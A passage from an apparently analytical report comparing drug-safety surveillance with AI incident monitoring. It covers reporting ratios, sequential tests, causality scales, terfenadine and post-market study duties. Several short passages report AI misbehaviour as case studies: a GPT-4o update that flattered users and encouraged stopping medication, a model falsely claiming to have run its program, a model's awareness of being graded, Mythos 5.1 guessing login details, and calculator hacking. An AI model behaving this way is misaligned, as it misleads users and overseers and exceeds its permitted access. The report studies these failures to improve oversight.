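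Selective reporting can greatly inflate a ratio. In Qi and colleagues' data, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis. The drug was the subject of mass litigation in the United States, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the reports. When the researchers counted only reports from health professionals, the ROR fell to 6.33. In the Canadian and Japanese databases, where lawyers appear to have had less influence, it was 6.24 and 10.5 respectively. An AI company facing a large lawsuit could see a similar rise in reports of whatever harm the plaintiffs allege.

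The condition a product treats may also cause the harm. Voxelotor, a drug for sickle-cell disease, was among the drugs that remained after the two checks, but the disease itself can cut off the blood supply to bone. When Qi and colleagues compared voxelotor reports only with other reports from patients with the disease, the ROR was 0.97. A chatbot marketed to people with depression might likewise receive many reports of suicidal thoughts because of who uses it.

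A low ratio can also mislead, because another product's reports may mask the harm. Suppose a product has five reports of a harm among its 1,000 reports, and the other products have 500 among 99,000. The PRR is 0.99, which looks reassuring. But 400 of those 500 reports might concern a single product with 1,000 reports. If analysts leave that product out, the other products have 100 reports of the harm among 98,000, and the PRR rises to 4.9.

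Qi and colleagues measured this effect by including 34 common drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. All 34 had an ROR below 1, and the median was 0.16. The RORs were low because a few other drugs (mainly steroids, osteoporosis treatments and the HIV drugs in the lawsuits) had supplied so many of the osteonecrosis reports that every other drug looked safer by comparison, not because the 34 drugs protect bones. Removing the dominant drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold.

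### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

A nonprofit that collects complaints about one bank's loan model has no other products to compare the model with. It wants to know whether the model harms some groups of applicants more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system.

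Suppose self-employed people make up 20% of the bank's applicants but submit 35% of the reports of wrongful refusal. They are overrepresented by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75, which is the product of two other ratios:

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average user. Relative reporting is the number of reports, including mistaken ones, that the group submits for each actual harm, compared with the average.

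The nonprofit knows only the overrepresentation, so it has to assume an upper limit for relative reporting. Dai and colleagues use 1.25 as an example. If self-employed applicants submit at most 1.25 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as the average applicant, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the model wrongly refuses them at least 40% more often than average.

The test works even if only 6% of wrongly refused applicants complain, provided that the percentage is the same in every group and mistaken complaints are rare. But if self-employed applicants might be twice as likely as others to complain, the lower limit on their relative risk falls from 1.75 to 1.75/2 = 0.875. Because this is below 1, the reports are no longer evidence of unequal treatment.

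No analysis of the reports alone can show which assumption is right. The bank could help by auditing a random sample of refusals from each group and checking how many of the wrongful ones led to a complaint.

### Testing reports as they arrive

The nonprofit will want to check for a problem every week, not just at the end of the year, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An ordinary statistical test might have a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. If she runs it 20 times at regular intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%, and it keeps rising with every further check.

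A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the analyst checks the data. Health authorities already use such tests to monitor vaccines and medical devices. Dai and colleagues tried several versions and favour one that works like a series of bets.

The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and bets that the group's share of reports is higher than some acceptable level s. After each report, she updates the stake:

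new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − s)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the nonprofit will tolerate a factor of 1.5 for self-employed applicants, so s is 1.5 × 20% = 30%. With λ = 1, a report from a self-employed applicant multiplies the stake by 1.7, and any other report multiplies it by 0.7. If the true share is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the analyst should not expect to make money. Ville's inequality implies that the chance of such a stake ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and cap the risk of a false alarm at 5%.

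If seven of the first ten reports come from self-employed applicants, the stake grows to about £14. If the eleventh does too, the stake reaches about £24 and the analyst raises the alarm.

An analyst who tests many groups at once needs a higher threshold. With 30 groups, the stake has to reach £600 instead of £20. A winning stake grows exponentially, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about twice as many reports. If self-employed applicants submit 60% of the reports, the stake typically reaches £20 after about 17 reports and £600 after about 36. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts λ automatically as reports come in.

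If the model harms two groups equally, the test tends to flag the larger group first, so a small minority may have to wait much longer for the same evidence.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on American reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. They allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241.

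The method picked out young men, the group now known to be most at risk, from only a few reports. It had two advantages that a regulator might lack. The researchers already knew which harm to look for, although a regulator might have learned of it from the first published cases. Young men also develop myocarditis more often than most people even when unvaccinated, so they would have been somewhat overrepresented in the reports even if the vaccine had been harmless. A regulator would have to compare the reports with the normal rate in each group.

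The mortgage test was harder. Dai and colleagues used 2019 American data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three large lenders had refused. They defined the harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways and ran each simulation 100 times.

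| Who complains | Average reports before the first flag, at a factor of 1.2 | Relative risk of the flagged group | Average reports before the first flag, at a factor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Everyone who is refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

The betting test generally flagged groups that actually had more of these refusals, even when most complaints came from people with weak applications. But the number of reports it needed rose steeply with the factor. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which mathematically does not add false alarms.

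A faster test, which relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large numbers of reports, did worse in one of the hardest conditions. At a factor of 1.6, with complaints mostly from people with poor finances, it needed an average of only 271 reports to flag a group. But the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which means they had suffered hardly any more than other applicants.

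The simulations also show that the assumption about reporting can fail badly. When everyone who was refused complained, one group submitted 2.3 times as many reports per actual harm as the average. When mostly people with poor finances complained, the highest ratio was 2.7. A nonprofit assuming a limit of 1.25 would have been wrong in both cases. A healthy debt ratio also does not prove that a refusal was wrong, because the lender may have had another good reason.

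### Sorting AI incidents into phases

Disproportionality can link a product to a harm, but policymakers also want to know whether a kind of harm is spreading. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow an idea from epidemic control. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities lacked reliable case counts but could still judge whether an outbreak was growing or declining. The paper proposes six phases for AI incidents:

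1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
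6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are few and mild, and controls are working.

Each phase would need a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. A type of harm can move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign the phases by computer, using the press reports in the AI Incident Database. They had a rare chance to check the result for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. The researchers applied the same rules to both sets of data from 2019 to early 2025. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This agreement is 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

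The press data showed no incidents in more than half of those months, while the state received at least one collision report every month. This is strong evidence against drawing conclusions from trends in news coverage, at least for harms that journalists rarely consider newsworthy.

They also applied the method to deepfakes, for which no official count exists. From 296 incidents, they estimated that the risk rose to a new level in March 2022 and stayed there for the next 43 months. The result held up when they changed the model's settings, which shows that the method is stable but not that it is correct. To estimate how widely people used deepfake tools, they had to rely on the number of users who had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

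Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the data as one input. They read the individual reports on self-driving cars and identified the main changes in California, such as the company Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The proposal is sensible but has little evidence behind it so far, because the researchers did the reading themselves and already knew the industry's history. A fair test would be to have several independent panels classify the same incidents, then check whether they agree with each other and with the state's records.

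### What counts as a product and a harm

All these methods depend on how analysts sort the reports. Even for medicines, Qi and colleagues had to convert thousands of brand names into active ingredients. MedDRA has no single term for osteonecrosis outside the jaw, so they also wrote their own rules to exclude probable jaw cases, which removed 9,804 of 33,964 reports. AI adds another difficulty, because one product name can cover many versions.

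Suppose a database contains 1,000 reports on each of ten versions of a chatbot. One harm appears in 2% of the reports on the June version, and in 0.5% of the reports on each of the other nine versions and on every other product. If analysts treat the June version as a separate product, its PRR is 4. If they combine all ten versions, the harm appears in 65 of 10,000 reports, and the PRR is 1.3, well below the usual threshold.

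Analysing each version separately can hide a fault that several versions share. If ten versions share a fault and each has two reports of it, none reaches the customary minimum of three, even though there are 20 reports in total. Analysts should therefore test for signals by version, by model family and by finished product, and adjust for the additional comparisons.

Categories of harm must be chosen with the same care. A category such as "gave false information" would combine a wrong date with a false claim to have finished a task, so a sharp rise in false claims about finished tasks might go unnoticed among thousands of minor errors. Narrower categories would reveal the rise, but analysts who choose categories after seeing the reports can make almost any product look dangerous. They should fix the list before seeing the reports and keep a record of later additions.

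Comparing observed with expected reports can understate a signal when one model dominates the database. Suppose one chatbot accounts for 80,000 of 100,000 reports, and a certain harm appears in 2% of its reports and 0.5% of the others. Its PRR is 4. But analysts calculate the expected number from all reports, most of which concern this chatbot, so they would expect 1,360 reports of the harm and observe 1,600, a ratio of only 1.18. Even if every report of the harm concerned this chatbot, the ratio could not exceed 100,000/80,000 = 1.25. A model with more than half of all reports could never reach the usual EBGM threshold of 2, so a regulator would need to use the PRR or ROR for it.

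Changing the comparison group can show how much a dominant product affects the results. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports in the comparison pool. The researchers repeated the analysis with reports on all children's medicines as the comparison group. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so its large share of the original pool had not hidden one.

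This remedy fails if every product in the database has the same fault. If all the leading chatbots encourage delusions equally often, each will have a PRR of about 1. A drug database is less vulnerable because it covers thousands of medicines for different conditions, whereas an AI database might consist mostly of reports on a few similar assistants.

AI developers, however, can count actual use, which drug regulators usually have to estimate. If a version has 20 reports of a harm in 4 million conversations, its reporting rate is 5 per million, and analysts can compare this with the rates for earlier versions without using the rest of the database. They should compare versions at the same age, because a new release may attract extra attention. Hammad and colleagues cite a study of 62 drugs that found most did not have the peak in reports that researchers once thought usually came within about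 two years of launch. An AI regulator would have to learn from its own data how reporting changes after a release.

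## From a signal to its cause, and from the cause to a new pre-release test

Investigators can use a high reporting rate to decide what to investigate, but they still have to find out whether the product caused the harm. If they also learn how, they may be able to design a test that catches the same fault in other products before release. Drug regulators introduced such a test after a hay fever medicine, terfenadine, disturbed some patients' heart rhythms. OpenAI took a similar step in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

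### How drug investigators judge a single case

For the woman whose skin turned yellow two weeks after she started a blood pressure drug, investigators would ask whether the timing makes sense and whether she recovered after stopping it. They would look for other explanations, such as viral hepatitis, and consider whether anything the drug does in the body could damage the liver. Giving her the drug again to see whether the damage returned would provide the strongest evidence, but doctors can rarely justify that risk after a serious reaction.

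The Naranjo scale, which Zaki (2011) sets out in full in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, assigns points to the answers to such questions. The woman's case gets 2 points because the damage followed the drug, 1 because she improved after stopping it, 2 because her doctor found no other likely cause, and 1 because blood tests confirmed the damage. The total of 6 falls in the "probable" range of 5 to 8. If she had also had hepatitis, the question about other causes would have subtracted 1 point instead of adding 2, and the total of 3 would have made the drug only a "possible" cause.

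The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala (WHO-UMC) uses categories without points:

| WHO-UMC category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing and the response to stopping are plausible, no disease or other drug explains the event, and the reaction is a specific, recognised one. It returns when the patient takes the drug again, if that test is necessary |
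| Probable | The timing and the response to stopping are reasonable, and other causes are unlikely |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and another explanation is plausible |
| Conditional | Investigators need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

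Experts sometimes choose different categories. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced assessors judge 48 hospital cases. For each case, two used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used a flowchart of fixed questions. The pairs agreed exactly in 34 cases with the WHO-UMC system and in only 22 with the flowchart, although the fixed questions were meant to make judgements more consistent. All four assessors worked in the same department, so assessors who don't work together might agree less often. An AI regulator that writes its own form for judging causes should first test it with several assessors.

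Timing can also mislead. Hammad and colleagues describe a patient who takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack. The pain was an early symptom of the attack, but the timing makes the painkiller look like the cause. Similarly, a person who is becoming delusional may start talking to a chatbot for hours a day, and relatives may later think the illness began with those conversations.

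### Terfenadine and the heart

The FDA approved terfenadine, sold as Seldane, in May 1985. It was the first antihistamine on the American market that caused no more drowsiness in trials than a placebo. Reports of dangerous heart rhythms followed. According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, physicians at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised the first case in the autumn of 1989.

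FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises one such case, published the next year. A 39-year-old woman on an ordinary dose of terfenadine had been fainting on and off for two days. She had also been treating herself with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug. Her QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically, was 655 milliseconds after correction for heart rate, compared with a normal limit of about 460 for women. She had torsades de pointes, a fast and unstable heart rhythm that can pass in seconds or turn into a fatal one.

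The ketoconazole she was taking blocks a liver enzyme that normally converts almost all terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. The antibiotic erythromycin also blocks the enzyme, and liver disease can impair it. Unconverted terfenadine then builds up in the blood.

Roy, Dumaine and Brown (1996), in *HERG, a primary human ventricular target of the nonsedating antihistamine terfenadine*, showed how the build-up could affect the heart. They studied the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as the cells recover from each beat. The researchers made frog eggs produce the channel and then added terfenadine. It blocked half of the current at a concentration of 350 nanomoles per litre. On the simplest model of binding, the share blocked at a concentration C is:

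share blocked = C / (C + 350)

At 10 nanomoles per litre, terfenadine would block about 3% of the current. At 100 nanomoles per litre, a level Roy and colleagues thought patients' blood might reach, it would block about 22%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because much of the drug in a patient's blood is attached to proteins. Fexofenadine did not block the channel.

Statistics from a reporting database could have linked terfenadine to abnormal heart rhythms, but regulators learned much more from the mechanism. They could see why most users came to no harm and which patients were in danger. Doctors could also be wary of any medicine that blocks the same enzyme, even one with no reports against it yet. The mechanism also pointed to a replacement, fexofenadine, which gave the benefit without the risk.

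The number of victims is unclear. *Early afterdepolarisation tendency as a simulated pro-arrhythmic risk indicator* (McMillan, Gavaghan and Mirams, 2017) reports 41 cases of torsades, one of them fatal. But the manufacturer's 1992 warning already mentioned "deaths", so the count of one death is probably too low.

Regulators first tried to keep the drug on sale and change how people used it. The manufacturer wrote to doctors in August 1990. In July 1992, the FDA (1992) announced a boxed warning and 600,000 messages to health professionals. The FDA explained in *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) that these measures reduced dangerous prescribing but did not end it. Pharmacy software missed some dangerous combinations. Patients also kept leftover pills until the next allergy season, when they might be taking an antibiotic from a different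 doctor.

Even so, the FDA judged that terfenadine's benefits outweighed its risks until it approved fexofenadine as a separate drug in July 1996. Six months later it proposed to withdraw terfenadine, whose approval formally ended in November 1998 under the FDA's notice of the same title (1998). The decision depended on whether patients had a safer alternative as well as on knowing the cause.

### A heart test before approval

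Trials before 1985 were unlikely to find the problem. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, points out that people and animals taking terfenadine alone convert it efficiently, so little of the harmful form reaches the blood. Companies also did not routinely test new drugs for effects on the QT interval.

According to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*, at least three drugs besides terfenadine (cisapride, astemizole and grepafloxacin) left the market by 2001 because of torsades, and researchers traced the problem to the same channel. In May 2005, the ICH, the body behind the guideline on trial size, published two guidelines on the subject. S7B covers laboratory and animal studies, including a test of whether the drug blocks the hERG channel. E14 covers studies in people and called for a "thorough QT study" of most new drugs that enter the bloodstream.

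In that study, healthy volunteers take the drug while researchers record their heartbeats. *FDA's insights*, an account of the agency's approach, explains that the study is meant to rule out an average increase in the QT interval of 10 milliseconds over placebo. Some volunteers take a drug already known to lengthen the interval. If the study does not detect that drug's effect, then finding no increase with the new drug is only weak evidence that there is none.

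These tests avoid the sample-size limit set by the rule of three because they measure a step on the way to the harm that is far more common than the harm itself. A company might need 30,000 patients to see one case of a 1-in-10,000 rhythm disturbance, but it can detect channel blocking in a dish of cells and a longer QT interval in a small group of volunteers. Regulators had to know the mechanism to choose the right step to measure.

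*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* reports that no new drug was withdrawn for this kind of heart effect between 2005 and at least 2021. The tests may be the reason, but companies already knew about hERG by 2005 and might have avoided such drugs anyway.

Lester (2021), in *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*, writes that the tests behind this clean record are highly sensitive but not very specific, and that companies may have abandoned useful drugs because of them. Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, blocks the hERG channel but does not cause torsades, because it also blocks another channel, which offsets the effect. About 19% of the drug studies that the FDA had recently reviewed showed some lengthening of the QT interval.

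A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Of 1,000 candidate drugs, 20 would cause torsades. The test catches 19 of them but also flags 15% of the 980 safe ones, or 147. Only 19 of the 166 flagged drugs, or 11%, are dangerous. Nobody can count the real losses, because patients never received the abandoned drugs. The guideline is only partly to blame for them. Lester notes that E14 was meant to help decide how closely to monitor patients' hearts in phase III, not to give a final verdict on a drug, so companies that abandoned a drug at the first bad result went further than it required.

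Researchers and regulators have since revised the approach. CiPA, an international project launched in 2013, tests a drug on several heart channels, feeds the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, and compares the predictions with results from heart cells grown from stem cells. From 2015, companies could also use early trials to estimate a drug's effect on the QT interval, by relating changes in the interval to the amount of drug in each volunteer's blood. Lester cites unpublished figures in which thorough QT studies fell, over about five years, from 62% to 34% of the QT studies that companies submitted.

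A 2020 draft revision gave the laboratory and animal tests more weight. If a drug passes both, which Lester calls a "double negative", the company may need less evidence from volunteers. This helps most with drugs too toxic to give healthy people, such as many cancer treatments. *Multi-laboratory comparisons of manual patch clamp hERG data generated using standardized protocols* confirms that the updated guidance allows such results to inform decisions late in a drug's development.

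### Finding the cause of an AI failure

Investigators can run an AI system on the same case as often as they like, with and without the suspected cause. No doctor can do this with a patient, because the patient has changed by the second dose of a drug, and nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without it.

Balendran and colleagues recommend that investigators first reproduce the error, then vary the conditions to look for similar errors, and then remove or replace one component at a time. In a hospital, the components might include a scanner, the software that prepares its images and the way staff read the result. Balendran and colleagues warn that if nobody looks for the cause, the hospital may switch the system off and disrupt the work that depends on it.

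In June, the bank changed both its model and the software that prepares applicants' data. To find the cause of its refusals of self-employed applicants since then, investigators run 500 applications from self-employed people through all four combinations of old and new model and old and new software. The table shows how many applications the system refuses under each combination.

| | March data software | June data software |
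|---|---|---|
| March model | 150 | 235 |
| June model | 155 | 240 |

The new data software adds 85 refusals with either model, while the new model adds only 5. Inspection shows that the software records self-employed people's income after tax, but the model was trained on income before tax. When the bank corrects this and reruns the files, refusals fall back to 155.

If the four numbers had been 150, 152, 154 and 240, the two changes would have done little harm separately but much more together. Replacing either component would then appear to solve the problem, so an investigator who tried only one replacement might blame the wrong team. With five changes there are 32 combinations to test, and the developer may be unable to afford them all if each requires retraining a large model.

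A language model's replies vary between runs, so investigators have to compare rates. If a fault appears in 30 of 1,000 reruns with a certain tool connected and in 3 of 1,000 without it, the tool is almost certainly contributing. Investigators also need the full conversation, the settings and the exact version. If the old version is gone, they can show at most that a similar model has the fault. Without the conversation, they can show that the model tends to produce such replies, but not why it produced this one. A website or database that the model consulted may also have changed. Without this evidence, many AI cases would end up in the equivalent of the "unassessable" category, even though software should be easier to investigate than a patient.

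Reruns also can't show whether a reply harmed the person who read it, only why the model gave it. To assess harm, investigators still have to ask, as a doctor would, about timing, other possible causes and whether the person recovered after they stopped using the system.

Examining a model's internals can narrow the search for a cause. In the browser-game case from Anthropic's September 2026 card, the description of the model's activations suggested that the model was not simply confusing a plan with a result when it claimed to have run its program. This is weak causal evidence, because a description alone cannot show that the internal state led to the false claim. Investigators would have to weaken the activation pattern and rerun the chat to test that.

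Anthropic intervened in this way when it suppressed Mythos 5's representation of being graded, but that experiment involved coding exercises and does not explain any particular incident in real use.

Sometimes the cause lies in the training rather than the finished model, as when faulty exercises led Mythos 5.1 to guess login details. The best way to check that diagnosis would be to train models without those exercises and see whether they still guess.

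### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update before release. OpenAI ran its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts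 and the favourable results, and it released the update.

The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also trained the model on such ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore tend to do well in the trial, and adding more users would not have fixed this.

Users noticed within days. Dai and colleagues describe posts showing the model encouraging people to stop taking their medication or agreeing that the earth is flat. Others complained of worse answers to quantitative questions. The posts left little doubt that the problem existed, but they were a poor guide to how often ordinary users encountered it, because some people had deliberately provoked the model to see how far it would go.

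By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, which it called an early assessment, it said the update had combined several changes, including the new reward for good ratings, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

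There is little doubt that something in the update caused the behaviour, because it appeared with the update and the earlier version that OpenAI restored gave more balanced replies. In drug-safety terms, the update was a "certain" or "probable" cause. The evidence that user ratings were to blame is much weaker, though the explanation is plausible, so the ratings were a "possible" cause. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, or with each combination of changes, and compared the results.

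OpenAI nevertheless changed its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and list known limitations with each update.

### When a requirement can move before release

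In both cases, people using the product revealed a fault that no pre-release review had looked for, and a check for that fault then became part of the review. With terfenadine, this took about 16 years from the first recognised case to the guidelines. OpenAI announced its new tests within about a week. It could act quickly partly because developers can test for sycophancy directly, by giving a model a user's bad idea and seeing whether it agrees. They can do this without knowing which part of the training produced the behaviour, although they need to know that to prevent it.

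A developer can know about a fault and still have a poor test for it. OpenAI knew about calculator hacking when it simulated the deployment of GPT-5.4, but the simulation predicted about a twentieth of the real rate. A regulator that had made that forecast a condition of release would have gained false confidence.

One remedy comes from the thorough QT study, which always includes a drug expected to produce a positive result. An AI developer could use a withdrawn version of its model in the same way. A valid test for sycophancy should fail the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and pass the version that OpenAI restored. The developer can run this check only if it keeps the faulty version after withdrawing it, along with some of the conversations in which users encountered the problem. It should also run the test on versions that users found satisfactory, to learn how often it would block a harmless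 release.

Even a valid test covers only the faults it was designed to find. Arsenic trioxide, a cancer drug, and pentamidine, which treats infections, do not block the hERG channel directly, yet both can lengthen the QT interval and cause dangerous heart rhythms. The hERG test alone would not detect this risk, so doctors still have to report heart problems in patients taking drugs that passed it.

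## How drug law and AI law connect release to later duties

Some faults will pass every test before release, so someone must have a duty to look for them afterwards. Drug law creates much of that duty at approval, when regulators record which questions the trials left unanswered and can order the company to investigate them. AI law has many of the same parts, including documents, logs and incident reports, but connects them more loosely.

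### When the FDA may order another study

Since March 2008, section 505(o)(3) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA require a company to investigate a serious risk. The agency can do this when it approves a drug, or later if it learns new safety information. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance for companies, lists the three permitted purposes: to assess a known serious risk, to assess a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected one when the data suggest it might exist.

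The agency must try the less burdensome sources of evidence first. It may order a study only if it finds that adverse event reports and its own active surveillance will not be enough, and a clinical trial only if it finds that a study will not be enough. In a clinical trial, the investigators decide who receives the drug. The law counts every other investigation as a study, including a comparison of health records or an animal experiment.

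| Source of evidence | Who does the work | A question it might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | The FDA, using what patients, doctors and companies send | Does the drug cause a rare skin reaction that starts soon after the first dose and seldom occurs otherwise? |
| Active surveillance | The FDA, running standard programs on Sentinel's health records | Do users have more strokes than similar patients on another drug? |
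| Study | The company | Does the drug cause cancer in rats? |
| Clinical trial | The company | Does the drug lengthen the QT interval? |

Suppose the FDA suspects that a new arthritis drug causes heart attacks. Reports of heart attacks among users cannot show whether the drug is responsible, because many older people have heart attacks anyway. The FDA could use Sentinel to compare users with patients on another painkiller, but the comparison might be unfair if the records leave out smoking and weight. The FDA could then order the company to set up a registry that records both. If doctors were giving the drug mainly to frailer patients, the registry data might still be misleading, and the FDA could order a randomised trial.

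Under the guidance, if the FDA needs more analyses than its surveillance system can handle, it may order the company to do a study instead. A company's duties can therefore depend partly on the agency's workload.

This order makes sense for drugs because each step usually costs more than the last, and a trial gives people a drug already under suspicion. For software, an experiment may be the least expensive step. Investigators of the bank's loan model could rerun 500 old applications long before enough applicants complained to reveal a pattern. An AI regulator could therefore adopt the principle of starting with the least burdensome evidence without copying the FDA's order.

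Each order has a timetable, generally with dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. The FDA keeps measuring progress against the original dates even if it accepts that the company needs longer. A company that misses a date breaks the law unless it can show good cause.

### The EU's risk management plans

In the EU, a company must submit a risk management plan with its application to sell a medicine, according to EMA's *Risk management plans*. *Risk Management Plans*, an account of one company's experience, explains that the plan sorts safety concerns into three lists. *Identified risks* are harms for which there is adequate evidence that the medicine causes them. *Potential risks* are harms that there is some scientific reason to suspect it causes. *Missing information* means gaps in knowledge about the medicine's safety, such as in pregnancy or over many years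 of treatment.

A plan for an invented drug might contain these entries:

| Entry | Basis | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| Identified risk: liver damage | Twelve cases in the trials, none with the placebo | Tell doctors to test patients' blood, and measure how often the damage occurs in ordinary use |
| Potential risk: bowel cancer | Tumours in rats | Follow patients through cancer registries for ten years |
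| Missing information: pregnancy | The trials excluded pregnant women | Record the outcome when a patient becomes pregnant |

The list of missing information is unusual because the company has to write down what it does not know, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the EU had required such a plan for rofecoxib in 1999, people with heart failure should have been on that list, since the trials had excluded them.

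The company must update the plan as answers arrive or new concerns appear. Since 20 October 2023, the EMA has published the main body of the plan for every medicine approved through the EU's central procedure. It previously published only a summary for most of them.

Plans usually involve more than waiting for reports. Bouwman and colleagues found that 410 of the 498 new medicines they studied (82%) came with additional safety work. For 43 medicines this work was a condition of approval, and for 54 it was a specific obligation attached to a conditional or exceptional approval. For most of the rest, the regulator required the work without making approval depend on it.

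Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the plans have been adequate, partly because only one of these medicines was withdrawn for safety reasons. But few withdrawals could also mean that the extra work missed safety problems.

Naming a gap also does not guarantee that anyone fills it. *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans* (Kameyama, Ide and Maeda, 2026) found 199 items of missing information in 101 of the 330 Japanese plans it examined. The companies had arranged additional surveillance for 69% of the items. Ordinary reports may be enough for some of the other 31%.

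### How often companies finish the work on time

FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers the year to 30 September 2024. At the end of that year, the agency counted 1,147 of companies' 1,636 open requirements (70%) as on schedule. That count includes 616 studies that had not begun because their starting dates had not yet passed. Among the other 1,020 requirements, only 531 (52%) were on schedule.

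The delays differ greatly with the reason for the study:

| Why the FDA required the study | Open requirements | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| To investigate a serious risk, under section 505(o)(3) | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| To confirm the benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| To confirm results from animals | 18 | 0 |

The last group appears to be on schedule because companies can do those studies only in an emergency, such as an outbreak of the disease the drug treats.

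Tracking one year's requirements gives a better idea of what eventually happens to them. Of the 316 that the FDA set in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) by September 2024, and 75 (24%) were late. The FDA had released companies from another 64 (20%), which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug. It sometimes replaces the old requirement with a revised one. When it doesn't, the question the study was meant to answer may remain unanswered.

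The official figures probably understate the delays in studies of children, because when the FDA extends a study's deadline, it treats the new date as the original one. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* used the first deadlines and found that companies had completed fewer than 25% of the studies on time, and fewer than 60% even ten years after approval. Trials in children are hard to run, partly because few families can or will take part, but doctors treat children with these drugs before the studies are finished.

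Confirmatory trials matter most after accelerated approval, which has a lower initial threshold for evidence, as ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* followed the drugs approved this way from 2012 to mid-2021. According to HCPLive, 54 of the 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 were late.

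*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that, for cancer drugs that reached the market early, companies were late in meeting 61% of the follow-up obligations set by EU regulators and 40% of those set by the FDA. It argues that companies have little to lose by delaying once a drug is on sale, because regulators rarely use their powers to punish them.

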